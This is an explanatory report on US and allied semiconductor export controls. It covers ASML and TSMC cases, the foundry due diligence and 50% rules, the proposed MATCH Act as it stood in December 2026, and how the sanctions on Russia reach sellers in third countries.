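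A year later BIS exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. An American engineer can now work on a machine in China for ASML, if the sale is otherwise legal, but cannot do the same job for SMIC. The restriction now mostly limits Chinese companies' ability to hire experienced Americans.

### A Dutch machine with American parts

Suppose ASML wants to sell a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine for €60 million to a Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips. The machine contains €9 million of controlled American parts, or 15% of its value. That is below the ordinary 25% threshold, so under that threshold American law would not cover the sale.

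How American law treats the machine depends on how accurately it can place one layer of a chip on top of another. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980 "perfectly capable" of making chips of the 7-nanometre class, though it is not among ASML's most accurate DUV machines. In November 2023 BIS set a zero threshold for machines like this one, so the €9 million of parts brought the sale under American law, as a single controlled part would have. BIS exempted any machine already on the exporting country's own control list. Japan had listed such equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did so on 9 September 2024, and from that day ASML needed a Dutch licence instead of an American one.

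ASML's more accurate machines meet every condition of the 2024 equipment version, because they contain chips made with American tools and the buyer is in China. But BIS does not require a licence if the machine comes from one of about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. When BIS drew up that list in December 2024, it left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. A machine that ASML can export with only a Dutch licence would need an American one if a company shipped it from Singapore.

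The United States claims broad legal authority over ASML but mostly refrains from using it while the Dutch government applies its own law. Patel and colleagues argue that this weakens the controls, because Japan and the Netherlands often follow a new American control about six months late, or never, and Chinese buyers use the time to stockpile. TSMC gets no such exemption for AI chips, so its factories are the main test of whether the rule works.

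### How TSMC made chips for Huawei

The Canadian firm TechInsights discovered the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend chips in October 2024, when it took one of the chips apart. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025.

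Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would require between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. TSMC's dies could have covered them all, though SMIC supplied some. These are one firm's estimates, but even if they are double the true figures, TSMC supplied a large part of the dies for China's leading line of AI chips.

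The law already covered these dies, both because Huawei was the buyer behind the order and because the dies were powerful enough to fall under the advanced computing version of the rule. The weakness was in the knowledge condition. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, sees a chip's layout and the name on the order, but not necessarily the finished product's data sheet or who will put the die into a server. If a customer gives false information about both, the foundry can break the rule without knowing it.

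BIS can also write directly to a company to say that a foreign-made item falls under American law. It sent TSMC such a letter in November 2024, and TSMC then stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

### Guilty until measured

Under the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS now presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre AI chip. The foundry needs a licence unless it can rebut this presumption. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025), foundries and packaging companies had to comply from 31 January, about two weeks after publication. BIS describes the aim as "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders (Federal Register, 2025).

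ArentFox Schiff lists three ways to rebut the presumption:

- The designer has approval or authorisation under the BIS rules, and attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

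The transistor count is useful because the factory can estimate it without trusting its customer, by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest GPUs fits 224 million, so the threshold of 30 billion transistors corresponds to about 134 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors and Apple's main phone processor of 2023 has 19 billion, so the threshold separates most phone chips from most data-centre chips.

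The transistor test does not reveal who the customer is. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get networking chips made at TSMC, and that TSMC had also made Huawei's data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930. Huawei is barred from buying such chips whatever their size, but a small chip ordered under another company's name can pass the test. A member of Congress also called on the government to enforce the checks on chipmakers' customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

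The November 2026 rule removes both transistor-count routes if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent company, is in China, Russia or another country in the groups that BIS treats as a concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies as having a high risk of diversion. Only designers with American approval or authorisation can still rebut the presumption.

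*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade paper *Electronic Times*, identifies the target as Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia. Such a company could split an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the threshold and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The article says honest companies are hurt too, because small designers without American approval had relied on the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies that could certify the count are Korean.

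The change may affect Chinese chip designers far beyond AI. A phone processor with 19 billion transistors from an unapproved Chinese designer used to avoid the controls because its transistor count was low enough. As written, the new rule requires TSMC to treat it as a data-centre AI chip, even though it clearly is not one. The effect on designers depends largely on how readily BIS grants approvals. A front company in a country outside the named groups, such as Japan or Germany, can still rely on the transistor count if it hides its Chinese parent well enough.

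### Who owns the customer?

The September 2025 rule often called the "50% rule" was also a response to hidden ownership. It restricts businesses that are at least half owned by listed companies. In an example from the research firm Kharon, one listed company owns 35% of a business and another owns 15%, so the business is restricted because their stakes add up to 50%. If that business owns half of another company, that company is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined stake in it is only 25%. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule. A seller who knows that a listed party holds a stake but cannot find out its size has to get a licence.

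The versions of the foreign direct product rule for listed companies would depend on ownership in the same way. If Huawei held 10% of a chip designer and other listed companies held 40%, the strict Huawei version would apply to the designer's orders at TSMC. TSMC would have to trace its customers' shareholders as well as measure their chips.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended the worldwide controls on rare earths that it had announced that October. The American rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted, so lawyers told companies to use the year to check who owned their customers (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*).

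Days before the deadline, BIS extended the suspension by two months. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled this in September, citing talks on a broader deal with China. *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-linked *Global Times*, reports that Beijing responded on 9 November with its own two-month extensions, covering tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities. During the suspension, a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed parent is still off limits, but the seller has to identify it.

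Trade diplomacy has also affected the Entity List. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Washington had held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list to avoid raising tensions. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, and a committee of US government agencies had approved adding them the year before.

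### Is this legal?

A state's power to make law usually rests on territory or nationality, so the state can regulate what happens within its borders and what its citizens and companies do abroad. When a Taiwanese company sells a chip to a Chinese one, neither basis obviously applies. The only link to the United States may be a machine that the factory bought years earlier.

European governments objected to such rules in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin did not give Washington authority over whoever held them abroad. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban, and Washington lifted the measures that November. The objection is stronger for TSMC and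 ASML because, unlike that subsidiary, they have no American owner.

The United States relies first on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cites as its authority. The Act authorises controls on exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". This helps in an American court, but it assumes the jurisdiction that foreign governments dispute. A better argument is that the rule sets a condition on the use of American technology. Nobody has to build a chip factory with American machines, and a country may refuse to let its technology strengthen a military rival. The weakness of this argument is that BIS imposed its conditions after factory owners had already bought the equipment without them. States also claim some power to act against foreign threats to their security.

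BIS does not claim that its rules displace foreign law. Under *Part 734*, complying with one country's export law does not excuse anyone from complying with another's, so a company must deal with any conflict itself.

In practice, companies obey because they depend on American suppliers. A foundry that defied BIS could lose the spare parts, software and engineers that keep its machines running. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. These pressures may explain why no court has settled the question for chips. TSMC has more to lose from a break with its suppliers than it could gain from winning a case, and the exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan let Washington avoid a direct legal fight with their governments.

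The rare earth controls that China announced in October 2025 used much the same legal technique as the American rules, although China's foreign ministry regularly accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The controls would have required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology.

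## Why do the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restrict their own companies?

The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China partly because the United States pressed them to, and partly because they share some of its worries about China's military. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, restricts sales to particular Chinese companies. South Korea has no comparable rules for China, but its memory makers mostly follow American law and need American permission to equip their factories in China.

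The national rules cover different machines and began at different times, and Chinese chipmakers used these gaps to buy a great deal of equipment. In 2026 the US Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt rules as strict as American ones.

### Why lithography matters most

Lithography limits how small the details on a chip can be, and ASML dominates the market for the best machines. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

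Smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. k₁ depends on the factory's process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. "Immersion" versions hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35.

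| Type of machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

When a factory without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines exposes a layer several times, each exposure has to line up with the last to within a nanometre or two, an accuracy known as overlay. ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, achieve an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, while the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i achieve between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Much of the dispute between the US and Dutch governments has been about which side of the 1.5-nanometre threshold a machine falls on.

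*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese factories turned to DUV instead and have used it to make Ascend AI chips for Huawei. FDD Action, a Washington group that supports the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

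The ban on EUV sales may not have held completely. In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), but ASML denied it.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, which they did not publish. The Dutch government then extended its licensing in three stages:

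- From September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. The rule also covered some machines that deposit thin films.
- In September 2024 the government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.
- In April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment.

The Dutch rules do not name China, and the government decides on each application separately. The European Union normally sets trade policy, but EU law lets a member state add its own export controls for reasons of public security. The Dutch government said in 2023 that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Controls could also weaken that leadership, since Chinese customers help pay for ASML's research.

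Having its own licences also lets The Hague decide what ASML may sell, since Washington mostly exempts machines that the Netherlands controls.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The list covers lithography machines and machines for cleaning, coating, heating, etching and inspecting silicon. It does not name China, but Japan simplified licensing for 42 countries and territories that do not include China. Japanese officials said the aim was to prevent military use. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it had good reason to agree to an American request.

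Both lists cover specific types of machine. An American company, however, needs a licence to send even an unlisted tool to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. A Dutch or Japanese competitor can usually sell that plant a similar tool freely, and can repair the tools already there. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, a Washington foreign policy group that backs the bill, treats this difference as the main gap in the controls.

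American toolmakers still sell a lot of equipment to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips. In fiscal 2024, China accounted for 37% of Applied Materials' revenue and 42% of Lam Research's. The primer therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts restricted American firms with allied firms that lack "the same restrictions".

### Taiwan and South Korea

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries to its list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a permit. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so the listing probably changed little for the largest chip orders. It mattered more to smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials, parts and construction services, some of which had helped build factories linked to Huawei.

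The listing came eight months after TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei's chips. It let Taiwan punish such sales under its own law and showed good faith to the United States, which supplies most of Taiwan's weapons. Taiwan also has its own reasons, since its army would have to face any weapon that better chips helped China build.

South Korea joined the controls on Russia but has no China list like the Dutch or Japanese ones. Chips make up about a fifth of its exports, and China is the largest market for them. American law already restricts Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, so the South Korean government has not had to do so itself. It has acted most firmly against technology leaks that would create a competitor. Companies need approval to transfer "national core technology" abroad, and a court has jailed a former Samsung employee for passing memory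 technology to CXMT, the Chinese memory maker.

Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China. Samsung makes roughly a third or more of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. These plants use American machines, so the October 2022 rules could have stopped them from replacing equipment. Washington has changed the terms of its permission several times:

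| Date | American permission for the Korean plants |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS lets the plants receive equipment for one year. |
| October 2023 | BIS gives both companies open-ended permission for approved equipment. |
| August 2025 | BIS announces that it will withdraw this permission at the end of the year. |
| December 2025 | The United States approves equipment for 2026 under annual licences. |

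When BIS withdrew the open-ended permission, it said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. Annual approval gives Washington strong leverage over two companies that make most of the world's HBM. A Korean government that openly opposed American chip policy would put the plants at risk, which helps explain why Seoul has objected less loudly than The Hague.

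### What China bought in the meantime

Equipment sales to China rose by three-quarters between 2022 and 2024, when the main controls took effect. The first row below uses figures from the industry association SEMI, which include sales by Chinese toolmakers and to foreign-owned plants in China.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment sold in China | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
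| China's share of ASML's revenue | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue (years starting in April) | about a quarter | 44% | just over 40% |

China's share of world spending on this equipment rose from 26% to 42%. The US House of Representatives' committee on China found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest foreign suppliers, three of which are American. That was 66% more than in 2022.

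China's share of ASML's machine sales rose as the Dutch controls approached and took effect. It was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, when the three governments reached their understanding, 24% in the second quarter, and 46% in the third, when the Dutch licence requirement began. ASML held licences to keep shipping the newly controlled machines until the end of the year, though the Dutch government revoked part of one just before they expired. China's share was 49% in the first half of 2024, when the NXT:1980i was not yet on the Dutch control list.

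Stockpiling was only one cause. ASML said it was filling orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2022 or earlier, when it could not make enough machines to meet demand. Chipmakers elsewhere delayed purchases in 2023, which freed machines for China and raised its share of sales. Even so, the 2023 Dutch and Japanese rules took effect several months after they were announced, so any buyer with cash could buy machines before the rules applied.

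According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, down from a third in 2025. This drop is consistent with Chinese customers having bought early, although booming demand for AI chips elsewhere would also shrink China's share.

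### What the MATCH Act would change

Republican and Democratic members introduced the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The full name, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, describes the aim. The original House text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

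1. Within 60 days, BIS and the State Department list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers.
2. American diplomats meanwhile press the supplier countries to match the American controls.
3. By day 150, the two agencies tell Congress either that every supplier country has done so or which ones have not.
4. For any country that has not, the agencies extend American controls to its machines, parts and servicing.

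The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The United States could lift its controls once a country adopted its own, and would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules.

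The bill covers equipment that China cannot yet make in large numbers at a quality close to the market leader's. It names some types, including all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That would settle the dispute over the 1.5-nanometre line, since even ASML's oldest immersion machine would be covered. The bill also names tools that make vertical connections through silicon, which manufacturers need to stack memory dies into HBM.

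For most of this equipment, the ban would cover all of China. Today sellers can often supply a machine to a factory that makes ordinary chips but not to one that makes advanced chips, and they have to trust that the machine will stay in the first factory. Under a countrywide ban, they would no longer need to judge what a factory makes.

The original bill would apply stricter rules to certain factories, including plants that make advanced chips and, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), every plant run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC. Suppliers could not send these plants almost any item with an American connection, or service machines already there. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process.

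The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories, including the Samsung and SK Hynix plants. The exemption would not cover a new plant, or an old one sold to a Chinese company. Samsung and SK Hynix would still need the American licences they need now.

Sponsors have softened the bill since April. An amended version dropped the automatic ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in very cold silicon to make flash memory. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes this as a small concession, because BIS already restricts those tools for advanced factories. The more important change concerns servicing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the amended version would let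 them do so with American permission.

This change affects the part of the bill that would hurt Chinese factories soonest. If CXMT and YMTC already own enough machines for three years, a ban on new sales will have little effect on them before about 2029. IO+ reports that output would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines. A licence requirement could have much the same effect as a ban, but only if BIS refused the licences. The compromise therefore gives back to the executive some of the discretion that, in Tom's Hardware's reading, the bill was meant to move to Congress.

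*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that no future administration could undo these controls alone. That is true for only five years, because the original bill then expires.

### How much could ASML lose?

Estimates of ASML's possible losses vary because some count only lost servicing revenue and others count all the Chinese sales at risk. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual figure for servicing and up to $9 billion for all sales at risk. The $9 billion estimate is close to everything ASML sells in China in a year. With 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, a one-third share from China would be about €10.8 billion, and a one-fifth share, which ASML expects in 2026, would be about €6.5 billion. ASML would lose $9 billion only if Chinese customers also stopped buying its dry DUV machines. The original bill restricts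 those machines at listed factories but does not name them in the countrywide ban.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. Based on 2025 figures, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, several times the usual estimate for servicing alone. The figure is probably this high because few customers would buy a machine costing tens of millions of euros if the manufacturer could not repair it. The December text requires permission for servicing rather than banning it, so the loss could be much smaller.

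ASML could also face penalties in China. In 2026 Beijing adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML refused to maintain a machine under contract because BIS had denied a licence, it might break Chinese law by obeying American law.

### The argument between the allies

The Dutch government objects first to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, argued in June that "export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction". The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also insisted that allies should agree on restrictions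 through consultation.

A government that resents an export control may enforce it half-heartedly. This matters because enforcement depends on customs officers, inspectors and company staff in the exporting country, and BIS has far fewer ways of checking a warehouse in Veldhoven than the Dutch government does. But the voluntary approach has also involved long delays that let Chinese factories stock up. The earlier Dutch controls were not entirely voluntary either, since the government came under pressure before the 2019 decision on EUV.

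The bill's sponsors want American and allied companies to face the same limits. If BIS stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells one instead, the factory still gets a machine and Lam loses the sale. This is a fair complaint about etching and deposition, where American and Japanese companies compete directly. It does not apply to immersion lithography, because no American company makes those machines. The case for applying the bill to ASML therefore has to be based on security.

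The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch Finance Minister Eelco Heinen disputes that ASML's exports will give China a technological advantage. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with DUV machines. It is more plausible for additional machines, since Chinese factories already have hundreds. The Dutch parliament warned instead, in a letter to Congress in early December, that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

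Both sides expect China to build its own machines eventually. Dassen says limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop them faster, and other critics warn that factories cut off from servicing would take their ASML machines apart and copy them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. If Moolenaar is right, continued sales give ASML a few more years of revenue but do not save its Chinese business. The two sides therefore disagree about how much a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers, and neither has offered a good estimate.

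European critics also ask why ASML should give up sales when the United States let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. That argument was strong for most of 2026 but is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped those shipments. The defence bill that includes the MATCH Act would also ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

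The MATCH Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House leaders added it to that bill in July, along with two other export control measures. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

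Support grew in the autumn because of a scandal at Nvidia rather than anything ASML did. US officials allege that a businesswoman who had a relationship with Jensen Huang was a Chinese spy. She had been an executive at a company that prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. Nvidia has since rehired Huang as chief executive. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three measures on 3 December, just before questioning Huang at a public hearing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

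On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the text was weaker than the original (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still bar the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today.

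The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its own defence bill the same day. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the two chambers had been expected to file a single compromise, but their deal appeared to be collapsing. By the morning of 9 December it was unclear how they would reconcile the two versions.

Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that day for two days of talks. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had already suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its term on 3 January, so a delay past that date would mean reintroducing the act. Until it becomes law, ASML can keep servicing its machines in China and selling immersion machines there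 when the Dutch government grants a licence.

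## How do the sanctions on Russia reach sellers in other countries?

The United States and its partners ban almost all sales of advanced electronics to Russia, and they use lists, contract terms and threats to banks to discourage sellers in other countries from supplying them instead. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia's recorded imports of the goods its weapons makers need most fell by more than half and have not returned to their earlier level. China supplies about three-quarters of the remaining imports, often at high prices.

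### A ban with almost no threshold

The American rules took effect on 24 February 2022, the day the full-scale invasion began. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) requires a licence to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories on the American control list. The seven include electronics, computers, telecoms equipment, sensors and aircraft parts. BIS refuses nearly every application, but decides case by case on those for a few purposes, such as flight safety, humanitarian needs and supplies for Western-owned subsidiaries.

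The China rules restrict AI chips by performance, while the Russia rules mostly apply regardless of performance. A civilian buyer in Shanghai can get an ordinary processor with a total processing performance (TPP) of 100 without a licence, but a buyer in Moscow would need a licence, which BIS would refuse. Nvidia twice designed chips that just passed the China rules, but it cannot do the same for Russia. However, the Russia rules have to stop cheap parts that distributors stock worldwide, which is much harder than tracking a few models of data-centre chip.

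BIS also wrote two versions of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology. One covers Russia as a whole and applies to foreign-made goods on the control list if the seller knows they will end up in Russia or in something made there. BIS expected this version to produce 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 from the basic licence requirement.

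The stricter version applies to military buyers. It covers even ordinary goods that are not on the control list, except food and medicine, and BIS refuses every licence application. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, described it as a much stronger form of the Huawei rule, applied to 51 organisations in Russia and Belarus. BIS has since extended its controls on foreign-made goods to many ordinary products by listing their customs codes. It added 39 codes in April 2024, according to JD Supra's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

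The allies that joined the controls in 2022 are exempt from both versions. The first list had 32 countries, counting each EU member separately, and BIS included some that had promised controls but not yet introduced them. Because of the exemption, a Japanese company has to follow only Japanese law, and the United States gets help from Japanese customs officers.

China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not on the exempt list, so American law covers a controlled chip that a Chinese factory makes with American machines and sells to Russia. Many of these sales are probably already illegal under American rules, but they are hard to detect, and it is hard to punish a seller who needs nothing from the United States.

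### Fifty customs codes

BIS, the EU, Japan and Britain agreed on a list of the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies them by 50 six-digit customs codes, in these tiers:

| Tier | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Processors, memory chips, amplifiers |
| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, radio navigation, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Computer processing units, digital cameras, transistors |
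| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, telescopic sights, aircraft parts |
| 4.A | 11 | Chipmaking machines, printed circuits, test equipment |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

The list is a warning rather than a separate ban. A shipping clerk or bank employee can read the code on an invoice without knowing what the chip does. HSBC's *Critical Goods List* (2024), for example, combines the 50 codes with explosives and other goods named by the US government. In the EU, companies that sell these goods abroad have to check for the risk that the goods will end up in Russia. The European Commission (2025) explains that this duty also applies to companies that own or control a seller outside the EU.

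The codes are easy to check because they are broad. The code for processors, for example, covers washing-machine controllers as well as AI chips. A bank must either block every shipment under that code, which will stop a lot of harmless trade, or judge each buyer.

### A promise not to resell

The EU tries to control resale through its exporters' contracts. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) explains that an exporter selling priority goods, aviation goods or firearms must make the buyer promise not to resell them to Russia. New contracts have needed the clause since March 2024, and older ones since the start of 2025. Sales to close partner countries, which as of mid-2024 included Japan but not Singapore, are exempt.

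The contract must include a real penalty, such as cancellation or a payment. In the Commission's model text, the buyer also promises to watch its resellers and to answer questions about them within two weeks. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its government.

Putting the condition in the sales contract avoids the legal dispute over American rules that bind foreign companies, since the buyer accepts it by signing. But only the buyer signs, so if the goods pass through three more traders, the exporter has no contract with the one who ships them to Russia. The exporter also has to discover the breach and then pursue its own customer, which it has little commercial reason to do.

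### Listing the middlemen

Western governments also name foreign companies that supply Russia. The EU can bar its companies from selling sensitive goods to a named firm, or freeze the firm's assets. In April 2026, the Council of the EU applied tighter export limits to 60 more organisations, including some in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE. Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026) notes that the list also includes organisations in Thailand. The EU separately sanctioned 16 suppliers in China, the UAE, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

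The EU's 21st package of sanctions, on 23 July, added another 51 organisations, some of them in India, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In *21st package of sanctions*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) links the foreign firms to supplies of microelectronics, machine tools and chipmaking equipment. On 12 October the EU adopted nearly 1,600 new listings, its largest expansion of sanctions during the war. More than half concerned the production of ballistic missiles, according to Xinhua's *EU adopts nearly 1,600 new sanctions listings targeting Russia's military-industrial complex* (2026). Three days later, the Council of the EU announced in *Closing loopholes* (2026) sanctions on 12 more people and organisations for importing banned goods or evading energy and financial sanctions.

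A listing works best against a company with a reputation to lose, but many of the suppliers are tiny. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, identifies 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of critical goods between January 2024 and February 2025, an average of about $1 million each. The owner of such a business can open another under a new name. Hong Kong's government enforces only United Nations sanctions, which Russia can veto.

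American rules have a related gap. The 50% rule would also apply to affiliates of listed Russian firms, but while it is suspended, BIS does not automatically restrict a Dubai trading company owned by a listed Russian firm. Goods bound for Russia still need a licence. In October 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called for closer coordination with Washington, which suggests the two sides were not fully aligned.

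### The ban on sales to Kyrgyzstan

Since June 2023 the EU has been able to ban sales of particular goods to an entire country that passes them on to Russia. It first used this power in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. The ban covers two customs codes, for metalworking centres and network equipment, according to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026). Both are on the list of 50. The Atlantic Council reports that David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, had said such goods entered Kyrgyzstan "with the sole purpose of being re-exported to Russia".

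A countrywide ban removes the need to identify each front company. *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this as a shift from judging the buyer to judging the destination. But the EU took almost three years to use its power to impose such a ban, and then used it on a country where it had little trade to lose. A similar ban on China would be far more expensive. European governments avoid major sanctions on Beijing because they fear retaliation, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

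### Threatening the banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorises penalties on foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. These secondary sanctions can apply even if no American took part in the deal. The United States can cut a foreign bank off from the accounts at American banks that it needs for dollar payments. A small trader may not care about American law, but its bank usually does because it could lose those accounts. China's large banks should find it easy to choose dollar access over Russian business, because Russia took 2.7% of China's exports in 2025, less than a fifth of the American share.

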